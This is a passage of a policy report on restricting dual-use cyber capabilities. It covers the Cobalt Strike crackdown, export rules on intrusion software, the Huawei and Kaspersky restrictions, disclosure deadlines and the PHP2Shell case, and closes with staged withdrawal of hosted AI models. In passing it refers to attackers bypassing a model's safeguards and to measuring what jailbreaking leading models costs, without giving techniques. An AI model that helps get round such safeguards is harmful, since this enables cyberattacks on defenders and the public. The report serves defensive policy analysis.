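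In Bridewell's data, by contrast, Sliver's share of attack tools grew from about 15% in 2024 to 23.2% in 2025, while Cobalt Strike's fell from 42% to 38.4%. But the total number of servers fell from over 15,000 to 10,272, so the number of Sliver servers hardly changed. Bridewell also gives inconsistent 2025 totals for Cobalt Strike. One is 3,944 servers, a fall of about a third, and the other is more than 6,000, which would mean little or no fall.

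Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike's share of such servers fell from about two thirds to just over half. It attributes the drop partly to tracking more tools, and says that Cobalt Strike detections declined only slightly. Sliver lost fifth place in its ranking to RedGuard. Each company scans the internet differently, and one unusual network can distort the results. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp but brief jump in December 2025 that came from a single new organisation's address blocks.

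Brute Ratel, a commercial rival to Cobalt Strike, seems to have gained little. A cracked version leaked in 2022, before the campaign began, and Spamhaus counted 67 Brute Ratel servers in late 2024. Its share in Bridewell's data fell from 4.0% to 3.1% in 2025. A newer tool, AdaptixC2, overtook both Brute Ratel and Havoc in the last three months of that year.

Investigations of break-ins avoid some of the problems with counting servers. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had found Beacon more often than any other malware for five years in a row. In 2025 Beacon fell to fourth, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Beacon's share had once been more than a quarter. The drop is good evidence that attackers were using Cobalt Strike less.

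It is weaker evidence that attackers had become less capable. Bridewell saw AdaptixC2 being used by Akira, the group whose ransomware was the second most common malware in Mandiant's cases. Recorded Future (2026) still listed Beacon among the tools most often linked to activity after a break-in during the first half of 2026.

Skilled attackers therefore probably lost a familiar tool more than the ability to carry out attacks. Beginners may have lost more, given how much the NCA says they relied on Cobalt Strike's training material, but none of these researchers measured whether fewer people became victims. The campaign was still worthwhile, because each takedown cut criminals off from computers they had already infected, and there is no sign that it harmed paying customers.

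### What carries over to AI models

In the simple model, a restriction that slows only attackers always helps. Suppose attackers keep 75% of their speed because they have decent substitutes, and defenders keep all of theirs. The attackers' chance of finding a flaw first falls from 16.7% to 13.0%. If the withdrawal also cuts defenders to 40% of their speed, that chance rises to 27.3% instead. It is therefore tolerable for attackers to switch to other tools on the scale seen with Cobalt Strike, if defenders keep their access. Cobalt Strike doesn't find flaws, so these numbers illustrate the principle and don't estimate what the campaign achieved.

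The developer of a hosted AI model can cut off an attacker more easily than Fortra could, because it can close an account immediately, without a court order or the help of a hosting company in another country. But recognising attackers is harder. Criminals were running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, so Fortra could distinguish them from paying customers by the licence alone. Attackers and defenders using a hosted model send requests to the same system, so the developer has to judge them by their identity and behaviour, and when it makes a mistake, it can cut off defenders whose work looks like an attack.

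The Cobalt Strike approach therefore fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5. Anthropic could remove a single organisation from Mythos 5's list, but Fable 5 was open to the public, so closing accounts one at a time would have worked only if Anthropic could spot people using a bypass before they did much harm.

Open-weight models are more like Sliver, which anyone can download, so there is no customer list to check. If the licence lets everybody run the model, no copy is unlicensed, and a copyright claim like Fortra's would have little basis. Stolen weights from a hosted model would be closer to cracked Cobalt Strike, since every copy outside the developer's control would be unauthorised. The developer could ask hosting companies to remove those copies.

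Even then, somebody would have to find the copies. Researchers can find Cobalt Strike servers by scanning the internet because infected computers need to reach them. An attacker can use an AI model to search code for flaws on a private machine that accepts no outside connections. An attacker who then breaks into a company usually still needs a server to control the infected computers, and the police can take that server down whichever model the attacker used.

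## Earlier US restrictions: intrusion software, Huawei and Kaspersky

Fortra could tell customers from criminals by checking who had a licence. A government that restricts a dual-use technology has to decide for itself who the legitimate users are and how long existing users get to adjust. The US Commerce Department had faced both problems before it issued the June 2026 order. It took more than eight years to bring a rule on hacking tools into force, let companies support Huawei's existing networks for another fifteen months, and gave American users of Kaspersky's antivirus software about 100 days to find a replacement.

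### A spyware rule that caught defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member writes the list into its own export rules. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software", roughly meaning software that gets past a device's defences to take or change data or make a program run an outsider's instructions. According to Threatpost, a security news site, the aim was to restrict companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team, which supplied governments with software for spying on their citizens.

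The list covered the systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. So in theory, researchers could still send each other exploits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the US draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015. It would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS expected to approve most sales to American subsidiaries and close allies, but would normally have refused anything that supported zero-day exploits. The draft explicitly covered products for penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with permission). It also treated unpublished research on flaws and how to exploit them as controlled technology.

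BIS said it didn't know how the rule would affect businesses and asked for comments, receiving almost 300. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, said Google might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, bug trackers and chat messages. They argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug to the company that can fix it.

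Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, listed defensive tools that the wording would catch. Cisco had released a program that attacked the TeslaCrypt ransomware so that victims could extract the key and recover their files. Antivirus companies run captured malware in sealed test environments that have to communicate with it. Other tools prove that a flaw is dangerous by automatically generating an exploit for it, as some AI models now do. Bratus thought that restricting this automation would favour attackers, because defenders succeed by working at the scale of a whole organisation or the whole internet.

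Privacy International took the opposite view in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), saying that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. BIS also said that exploit code would need no licence. Bratus answered that a code sample is rarely enough, and that researchers also have to explain why it works and how to find similar flaws, which the draft could have controlled. This seems right, since a software maker often needs that explanation to patch the underlying mistake.

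The draft's breadth was partly an American choice. The digital rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that Britain's rules under the same agreement didn't affect vulnerability reporting.

Commerce withdrew the proposal, so it never stopped anyone's work. Japan's version did disrupt Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with prize money for breaking into phones. HP's Zero Day Initiative, which sponsored the contest at the time, bought every flaw contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the phone's maker. At an event in Tokyo, those details might go from a foreign researcher to an American company and then to a manufacturer in another country, and each transfer might need a licence.

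HP pulled out of the November 2015 contest. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, it blamed the complexity of getting import and export licences in real time. HP had reportedly spent over a million dollars on legal advice about the rules, though its threat research manager wouldn't confirm the figure to Threatpost.

The contest's organiser, Ruiu, planned to go ahead without HP. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar* (2015), he proposed handing the flaws directly to the makers' representatives in Japan, so that nothing had to pass through the United States first. The Zero Day Initiative, by then owned by Trend Micro, returned the next year and ran the contest in Tokyo in October 2016 (eWeek, *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks*, 2016), more than a year before Wassenaar's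 members fixed the rules.

The loss to defenders was therefore small and temporary. It seems to have come as much from uncertainty about the rules as from the controls. HP found Canada's rules clearer and still expected to take part in the next contest there. A company unsure whether it needs a licence may stop doing something the government never meant to prevent.

### Rewriting the rule

In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement didn't agree, but in December 2017 they accepted three changes, which the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes. The first change reworded the controls on equipment and software to refer to "command and control", which describes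 attack tools more precisely than the earlier wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software. The second exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. The third excluded products that only deliver basic software updates.

Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on the Fable 5 bypass, was one of the technical experts who worked on the rewrite. She told CyberScoop that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

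The United States took almost four more years to adopt the new text. BIS published its rule on 21 October 2021 and set it to take effect on 19 January 2022. After companies asked for more time, BIS moved the date to 7 March, and it published further corrections on 26 May, according to the Federal Register (2022). American exporters therefore had about four and a half months to prepare for the rule.

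### How the exemptions work

The rule treats knowledge and tools differently. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router. The researcher can send the company a description of the flaw, the exploit code and notes on how the exploit works, all without a licence. The description and the code aren't on the control list. The notes might be, but the exemption for "vulnerability disclosure" covers them because the company is responsible for fixing the flaw.

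That exemption covers identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, as long as the purpose is to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" covers exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) gives system administrators, software developers, company security teams and organisers of bug bounties as examples of such people. For technical knowledge, the exemption applies even if the recipient is a government.

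A program that delivers exploits and controls hijacked machines is more restricted. Exporters can still send one to most of the world under a standing permission called License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, excludes four groups:

- Anyone in a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.
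- Government users from a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia, even when they want the tool to fix a flaw. "Government" includes power companies, airports and railways if the state holds at least a quarter of the voting shares. The rule makes narrow exceptions for three listed countries, Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, whose national incident-response teams can receive tools.
- Private users in China, Russia and some other countries, unless they are subsidiaries of American companies, banks, insurers or medical institutions, or need the tool for disclosure or incident response.
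- Anyone at all, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that they will use the tool to break into a system without permission.

These distinctions can be awkward to apply. In one of BIS's examples, an American security specialist wants to train the incident responders of a corporate partner in one of the restricted countries. The training needs no licence unless local officials, or consultants who work for them, attend.

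Sharing for general research isn't covered either, because the recipient has to be responsible for a repair. Some commenters on the 2021 rule asked BIS to widen the definitions. BIS refused in 2022, saying that most of the information that concerned them, such as descriptions of attackers' methods, needed no licence anyway. It also kept the requirement to check whether a foreign researcher works for a government, despite a warning that this would discourage cross-border cooperation.

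The exception still protects much more defensive work than the 2015 draft would have, because it depends on who receives a tool and why. It also places fairly few limits on foreign employees in the United States. A Chinese engineer at an American security company, for example, can generally use these tools without a licence unless the engineer is acting for the Chinese government. The June 2026 order, by contrast, barred every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

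ACE was in force when Commerce issued that order, but it covers only certain categories on the control list. Commerce used a separate power for the order, so a defender couldn't rely on ACE to keep using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. BIS also said in its guidance that a security professional who tests foreign clients' systems by running software from an American server isn't exporting the software, which is consistent with its earlier advice on cloud software.

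### Huawei: fifteen months of support

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, requiring companies to get a licence to send them American technology. Updates and patches can count as technology, so the listing could have cut them off for phones and networks already in use.

Four days later the government partly reversed itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) took effect on 20 May and was due to end on 19 August. It allowed four activities:

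- maintaining existing networks and equipment, including with software updates, under contracts signed by 16 May
- supporting Huawei phones that were on sale by the same date
- telling Huawei about flaws in its products, as part of security research that kept existing networks and phones reliable
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised international bodies

Because of the cut-off date, the licence covered patches to an operator's existing network but not business under new contracts. Companies also had to keep a written statement for each export, explaining how it met the conditions.

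Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the licence gave operators "time to make other arrangements", and mentioned rural broadband networks in particular (US Department of Commerce, 2019). The original ninety days was a very short time to replace a network, and the government extended the licence five times. The first extension moved the end date to 18 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). The last, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020), came out on 18 May 2020, and the licence expired on 13 August.

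When Commerce removed the temporary licence that month, it kept the permission for security research in a narrower authorisation with no end date. This covers research and disclosure that help keep existing networks secure. Keeping it makes sense because a network still has flaws after its support contract ends, and somebody has to be able to report them.

The extensions kept networks running, but they made planning harder. Operators had to prepare for an end date that the government moved five times, twice by only about six weeks. A company that had rushed to meet the first deadline would have spent money that a less careful competitor saved. Users who learn to expect extensions may also be unprepared when one doesn't come.

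Supporting Huawei's networks carried less risk than it might seem, even if China could use them for spying. Without updates, operators would still have had the same equipment, but with more unpatched flaws for everybody else to exploit.

### Kaspersky: two deadlines

Kaspersky is a Russian company whose antivirus software ran on many American computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), published on 24 June, banned the software in two steps. From 20 July, Kaspersky couldn't make new agreements with Americans. From 29 September, it couldn't send updates to existing customers or run the cloud service that checks their suspicious files. Reselling the software and building it into other products also had to stop that day.

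The gap gave existing customers time to find a replacement while Kaspersky could no longer take on new ones. Antivirus software recognises new threats from lists that its maker updates constantly. Without those updates, it keeps running but misses more and more new malware. The order exempted training, consulting and threat reports that only provided information, because they didn't involve software on a customer's machine.

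Commerce was concerned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the security services. It didn't claim that the software was bad at stopping viruses. Antivirus software has access to almost everything on a computer, so Kaspersky could have copied files or installed malware. It could also have withheld updates from chosen customers to leave them exposed. The ban created a milder version of that last danger, because the order didn't require customers to uninstall the software, but anyone who kept it after 29 September stopped getting updates.

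Kaspersky arranged for an American company, Pango, to take over its consumer customers, reportedly about a million people. In September 2024, Kaspersky's software on many Windows computers removed itself and installed Pango's antivirus product, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but many said they hadn't expected an unfamiliar program to appear on their computers. Some also got a privacy program, UltraVPN. Customers with Apple computers or phones had to install the replacement themselves.

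The automatic switch probably protected people who would have ignored the deadline. It also showed the kind of access that worried Commerce, since Kaspersky could replace the software on its customers' machines without asking them again. There seems to be no public count of how many users had working protection from another company by 29 September, so it is hard to say whether 100 days was enough. The handover took place only in the last weeks of that period.

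Kaspersky had much more warning than its customers. The Justice Department referred the case to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce demanded documents in May 2022 and sent Kaspersky its initial decision in October 2023. Kaspersky responded with objections and proposed safeguards, which Commerce rejected as inadequate. Just over three years passed between the referral and the end of updates.

### Notice, exemptions and end dates

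The table compares these restrictions with the June 2026 order. For Huawei and Kaspersky, the last column gives the date when existing users' protection ended, not when the restriction ended.

| Restriction | Notice | What users could keep doing | End of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion-software rule | About four and a half months | Disclose flaws, respond to incidents and export tools to most countries | No end date |
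| Huawei | None, but partial relief after four days | Maintain existing networks and phones, and report flaws | 19 August 2019, later 13 August 2020 |
| Kaspersky | About a month for new sales and 100 days for updates | Get updates during the notice period; use training and advice afterwards | 29 September 2024 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A few hours at most | Nothing with either model at first | None; Commerce lifted the order on 30 June 2026 |

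The Huawei case is the closest to June 2026 in timing, because Commerce acted first and dealt with the effects on users afterwards. But Commerce allowed support for Huawei's existing customers to resume after four days, whereas the first American organisations waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back. Commerce had therefore already used a temporary licence for work under way. It could have let defenders finish checking or patching flaws they had found before 12 June, while barring new searches. Anthropic would have had to distinguish that work from new searches, which is harder than checking the date on a contract.

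Kaspersky had about three months to respond in writing to the initial decision, while Anthropic had 90 minutes, according to its own side. Commerce could move slowly with Kaspersky partly because the company's software had already been on American computers for years, so a few more months added little danger.

The effects of a restriction can outlast it. In the 1990s, US rules limited the strength of encryption in exported software, so browsers and web servers included a deliberately weak mode for foreign users. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many programs kept the weak mode. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited it. Somebody who could intercept a connection could trick both sides into using the weak, export-grade encryption, then break it and read the traffic. Americans were vulnerable too, although the rules had always allowed them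 to use strong encryption.

### When a delay isn't safe

The Huawei and Kaspersky restrictions are a limited guide to withdrawing an AI model because the Commerce Department was worried about the supplier in both cases. Ordinary criminals gained nothing from another 100 days of Kaspersky updates, but if criminals are misusing an AI model, advance notice of its withdrawal gives them more time to use it.

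In the simple model, suppose a sudden withdrawal halves the repair speed of the team with twenty-five known but unfixed flaws and cuts the attackers' rate from 0.02 to 0.015. As calculated earlier, attackers would then find about 1.4 of the flaws before the team fixed them. With 100 days' notice, during which both sides keep their original speeds, the number falls to 1.0. But if attackers have a bypass that raises their rate to 0.10 until the AI model goes offline, the number with the same notice rises to 3.8.

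In this calculation, notice helps the team only if the model speeds up repairs by a larger factor than it speeds up attackers. Here the model doubles the speed of repair, so notice helps as long as the model less than doubles the speed of attackers. A longer notice period increases the benefit or harm but doesn't turn one into the other.

Attackers also learn from advance notice when they will lose access, so they may hurry to use a model before then. Russia could have hurried to use Kaspersky's software in the same way in the summer of 2024, though there is no public sign that it did.

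The right length of notice also depends on how long a replacement takes. An operator may need years to replace a telephone network, but a company that has already approved a second AI model can switch in hours. A network keeps carrying calls after its support ends, and antivirus software that no longer gets updates still catches old viruses, but a hosted model stops working completely, so defenders need a replacement ready by the last day.

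## What disclosure deadlines teach about timing

Security researchers were setting notice periods long before anyone withdrew an AI model. A researcher who reports a flaw privately usually gives the software's maker a fixed number of days before publishing it. Publishing too early exposes users who have no fix, but waiting indefinitely lets the maker ignore the report, and attackers may find the flaw in the meantime.

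### How the main policies work

CERT/CC, the US coordination centre, publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw. Since 2021, if the patch arrives on time, the team has waited 30 days after its release before publishing the details, so that users can install it before attackers read them.

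In July 2025 Project Zero started a trial to help companies that build other people's code into their own products. These companies often learn about fixes late, as happens with the Linux kernel. Within a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but not the technical details, so that these companies know a fix may be coming.

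Anthropic also gives software makers 90 days to fix flaws that its models find, and generally waits up to 45 days after a patch before publishing the details. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its AI agents find in other people's software. OpenAI set no default deadline when it announced its approach in June 2025, because it expected its models to find more complicated bugs that would take longer to fix.

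| Policy | Time to fix | Wait after the fix | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | Active attacks, an unusually serious or trivial threat, or a fix that changes an established standard |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days | Seven days to fix if attackers already use the flaw; 14 days' grace if a patch is nearly ready |
| Anthropic | 90 days | Up to 45 days | Active attacks, or a maker that needs more time and is working on the fix |
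| OpenAI | No default | No default | Attacks, leaks, a revealing public patch or a stalled repair |

The last entry for OpenAI comes from a process it proposed in October 2026, described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). OpenAI is still asking maintainers and researchers how long the period should be.

### How long the deadline should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body such as CERT/CC setting a disclosure deadline, after which the software maker decides how fast to patch. Patching quickly costs more, and the maker bears only part of the harm to its customers, so without a deadline it patches more slowly than is best overall. A deadline makes the maker patch faster because publishing the flaw before a patch is ready would greatly increase the harm, including the maker's share.

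A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works. Let one unit be the harm attackers do in a month once they know about the flaw. Patching in *τ* months costs the maker 1/*τ* units, and the maker bears a quarter of the harm. Attackers find the flaw by themselves at the earlier rate of 0.02 a month, and all of them learn about it at the deadline, *T*. The maker chooses *τ* to minimise

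1/*τ* + ¼ × *L*(*τ*, *T*)

where *L* is the expected harm to customers before the patch arrives.

| Deadline | Patch arrives after | Harm to customers | Harm plus cost of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3.7 months | 3.7 months | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 months | 2.0 months | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| Immediate publication | 2.0 months | 2.00 | 2.50 |

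With any deadline between two and six months, the maker finishes the patch exactly on time. It isn't willing to pay for a patch in less than two months, so a shorter deadline leaves customers exposed until the patch arrives. The best deadline here is 3.7 months. If attackers found flaws five times as fast, the best deadline would fall to 2.2 months, so better AI tools for attackers are a reason to shorten deadlines. The numbers are too artificial to show whether 45 or 90 days is the better policy.

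Arora, Telang and Xu also found that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by changing a setting, the best deadline is shorter. But early publication can then hurt the users who can't.

### Whether publication speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested part of this theory in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC with records from SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. They estimated the chance that a maker would, at any given moment, patch a flaw it had not yet patched, and how publishing the flaw changed that chance.

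Publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If that daily chance stayed constant, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than makers of closed-source software.

The study measured the effect of publication, not of a deadline. A maker that knew CERT/CC would publish after 45 days may have hurried to patch the flaw before then, so the full effect of deadlines could be larger. But flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected patching speed. The study is also old, and it measured when patches came out, not whether fewer users were attacked.

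According to Google's own figures, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero's disclosure deadline was 90 days throughout, so something else must explain at least some of the improvement.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, a disclosure with a planned release date went wrong in its last two days. It covered PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the open-source programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. With the first flaw, if a request reached PHP's per-request memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data in memory and later treat it as valid. On one common setup, an attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in. The other flaw let PHP use memory left over from an earlier request after a fatal error.

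A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team came up with several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many extensions. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays several of the language's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

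In August 2026 the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could exploit the problem. The foundation made the fix its top priority, and PHP released it 71 days later, on 21 October. That is longer than CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline but within Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

The contrast with 2024 fits the theory that makers delay when nobody is pushing them, but it is weak evidence for deadlines because other things had also changed. By 2024, the working exploit had settled whether the problem was serious, and the foundation could pay several people to work on it full time.

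| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reported the memory-limit flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reported more ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reported further ways to attack |
| 16 October | Chainguard, which distributes secured software, heard that a PHP flaw was coming and found it that night |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE identifiers began circulating online |
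| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard published software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP's scheduled release, a day earlier than first planned |

#### Who had to know

The PHP team publishes source code, but most people install PHP from somebody else. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains that the fix had to go through Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, and ready-made packages that other companies build on. The team also helped distributors adapt the fix for versions it no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the team didn't know. Cloudflare and similar companies prepared filters to block attacks on sites that hadn't yet updated.

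OpenAI's five-stage process, which it based on this case, sets the order in which these groups learn of a flaw. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. Organisations that need extra time, such as distributors and firewall companies, learn of it next, followed by governments, which for PHP included the White House and CISA. Maintainers then tell a wider circle of distributors and operators shortly before release, and help everyone install the fix afterwards. They decide whom to tell, and how much, based on each organisation's role, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret.

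By the end, close to 100 vendors were keeping the secret, according to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member. If each of 100 vendors has even a 1% independent chance of leaking before the release, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 20 vendors, it is 18%. Telling most vendors late therefore reduces the risk but leaves them less time to prepare.

#### Where it slipped

After the identifiers leaked, PHP announced the release date and brought it forward a day, although distributors were still packaging the fix. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit working. Calif deleted the video, but copies kept circulating, and the foundation says the copies sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. A forum user who didn't know about the restrictions also broke the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke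 the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

Chainguard released early on purpose. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says other security vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild, and that disclosure guidelines allow an early release in that case. Adermann replies that those vendors had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaw. Barnes (2026) agrees with Adermann, arguing in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that somebody is always probing.

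Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the release. That was three days before the identifiers leaked, so somebody outside the group may already have known. But the foundation had found no working public exploit by the time of the release.

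The disagreement is partly about what should count as active exploitation, which many policies treat as a reason to publish early. Even if failed attempts count, Chainguard's decision is hard to defend. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) reports that PHP had reserved the right to release early if it saw active exploitation. Lorenc could have pressed PHP to do that, so that everyone got the fix together. Instead, attackers had more than six hours to study the patched program while most users were still waiting for it.

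Broadcom, which also distributes PHP, waited. Broadcom (2026) says it shipped its main packages less than an hour after PHP published, which suggests that a distributor could wait and still release quickly. But Broadcom competes with Chainguard, and it later corrected a claim that overstated how quickly another of its PHP products was ready.

In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the case with a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008 in DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw, but the details leaked 13 days after the patches came out. Chainguard's experience suggests that such requests are now less useful. Lorenc says the company needed only a hint, a frontier AI model and a basic prompt to find the PHP flaw, and Moussouris writes that giving skilled people a hint amounts to disclosure.

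This also creates a problem for Project Zero's 2025 change, since naming a product shows attackers where to look. The name alone may reveal little about a huge program in which people are always finding flaws, but much more about a small one.

#### After the release

Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that on 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from its incomplete earlier fix. PHP had disclosed a related flaw on 23 October, two days after the main release, but was only then preparing the patch, about four weeks later, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Until the patch arrived, users could protect themselves by switching off one setting. Volker Dusch, who helped PHP with the response, considered this flaw minor because it needed very particular conditions.

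### Attackers are faster than most repairs

Attackers often need only days to exploit a flaw once it is public. On 17 July 2026 the makers of WordPress, the website software, patched two flaws that together let an attacker take over a site, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Tenable's *wp2shell (CVE-2026-63030, CVE-2026-60137)* reports that several security firms confirmed attacks within days of publication.

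Some attackers don't wait for publication. VulnCheck, a vulnerability data company, identified 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of them on or before the day of publication, up from about 24% the year before. These figures cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all published flaws. When a flaw is already under attack, a longer deadline means more time without a patch.

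Organisations are much slower. In the Verizon study described earlier, the median time to fix a flaw was 43 days, so Project Zero's 30 days would end before half the repairs were done. Anthropic's 45 days would cover just over half. Phones and browsers that update automatically get fixed much faster, while old servers take longer.

PHP shows how bad this can get. On the day of the release, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix, according to InfoQ. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the flaws took hundreds of websites offline that day. VirusTotal counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 (15%) ran versions that PHP no longer supports, and only 85,000 had the latest release from before the emergency patches. Some of the others may have been safer than their version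 numbers suggested, because Linux distributors often add fixes without changing the number. Still, the security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch.

No deadline would help the owners of those systems if they never update. More time would mainly help the distributors and hosting companies that install fixes for other people.

### What a withdrawal notice has in common with a deadline

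A disclosure deadline and advance notice of a model's withdrawal both give defenders time to work, and attackers can use the same time. When the time is up, though, publication reveals a flaw to attackers, while withdrawal takes away a tool they may have been using.

A disclosure deadline also gives a slow software maker a reason to hurry, while withdrawing an AI model gives it no new reason and may take away the model it was using for the repair. PHP's team used Daybreak Red, OpenAI's vetted-access service, to check reports and exploits, although people worked on every patch. Losing that service in September would probably have slowed the checking more than writing the patches. OpenAI also recommends using frontier models to look for ways around a patch before release. PHP's incomplete fix shows that people can easily miss such gaps, even with AI help.

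Disclosure deadlines speed up fixes only when the software's maker is able to respond. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by late May 2026, at least 967 still had no known patch in November. Even allowing for false alarms and unreported fixes, a strict 90-day rule could have exposed hundreds of real flaws that volunteers hadn't had time to fix.

A withdrawal can put more makers in that position, because the deadlines for flaws they already know about keep running. In the simplified model above, a maker with a three-month deadline patches on time, even if losing the AI model doubles the cost of patching at any given speed. If the cost quadruples, the maker takes four months, and its customers spend a month exposed to a published flaw with no patch. The best deadline is then about six months instead of 3.7, so a researcher who knows a maker has lost its AI model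 has good reason to wait longer before publishing.

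## How a restriction could be sequenced

A developer or government that has to restrict an AI model can do it in stages, so that attackers lose access before defenders do. No full procedure for this seems to have been published, but Anthropic took some of the steps when it brought Fable 5 back, and the Commerce Department took others with Huawei and Kaspersky. *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester's advice to companies after the June shutdown, covers what customers can prepare. The table puts these measures in one possible order. That order and some of the steps are inferences.

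| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare the model with what attackers already have | Anthropic's tests of weaker models |
| 2. Block the specific misuse | Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 |
| 3. Stop opening new accounts | Inference from the Kaspersky ban, which stopped new sales first |
| 4. Suspend suspicious accounts | The Cobalt Strike campaign, which targeted only unlicensed copies |
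| 5. Keep access for verified teams with open findings | Woodward and Rogoyski for priority access; the link to open findings is an inference from the Huawei licence |
| 6. Offer a fallback model and export of unfinished work | Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8, and Forrester; export is an inference |
| 7. Set a review date and an order of return | Inference from the Huawei licence and the staged return in June |

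### Comparing the model and blocking the misuse

The comparison with other models comes first because it determines whether the later steps are worth taking. The government could have run the prompts from Amazon's report on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a Chinese open-weight model the day it received the report. Anthropic ran that comparison later, and the government hasn't said whether it ran one before issuing the order.

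A quick test like this covers only reported misuse. Judging how bad the next bypass could be requires broader tests, like those AISI runs. The comparison should also include the cost of getting past each model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. If a rival model is about as capable and much cheaper to misuse, restricting the better-protected one won't achieve much.

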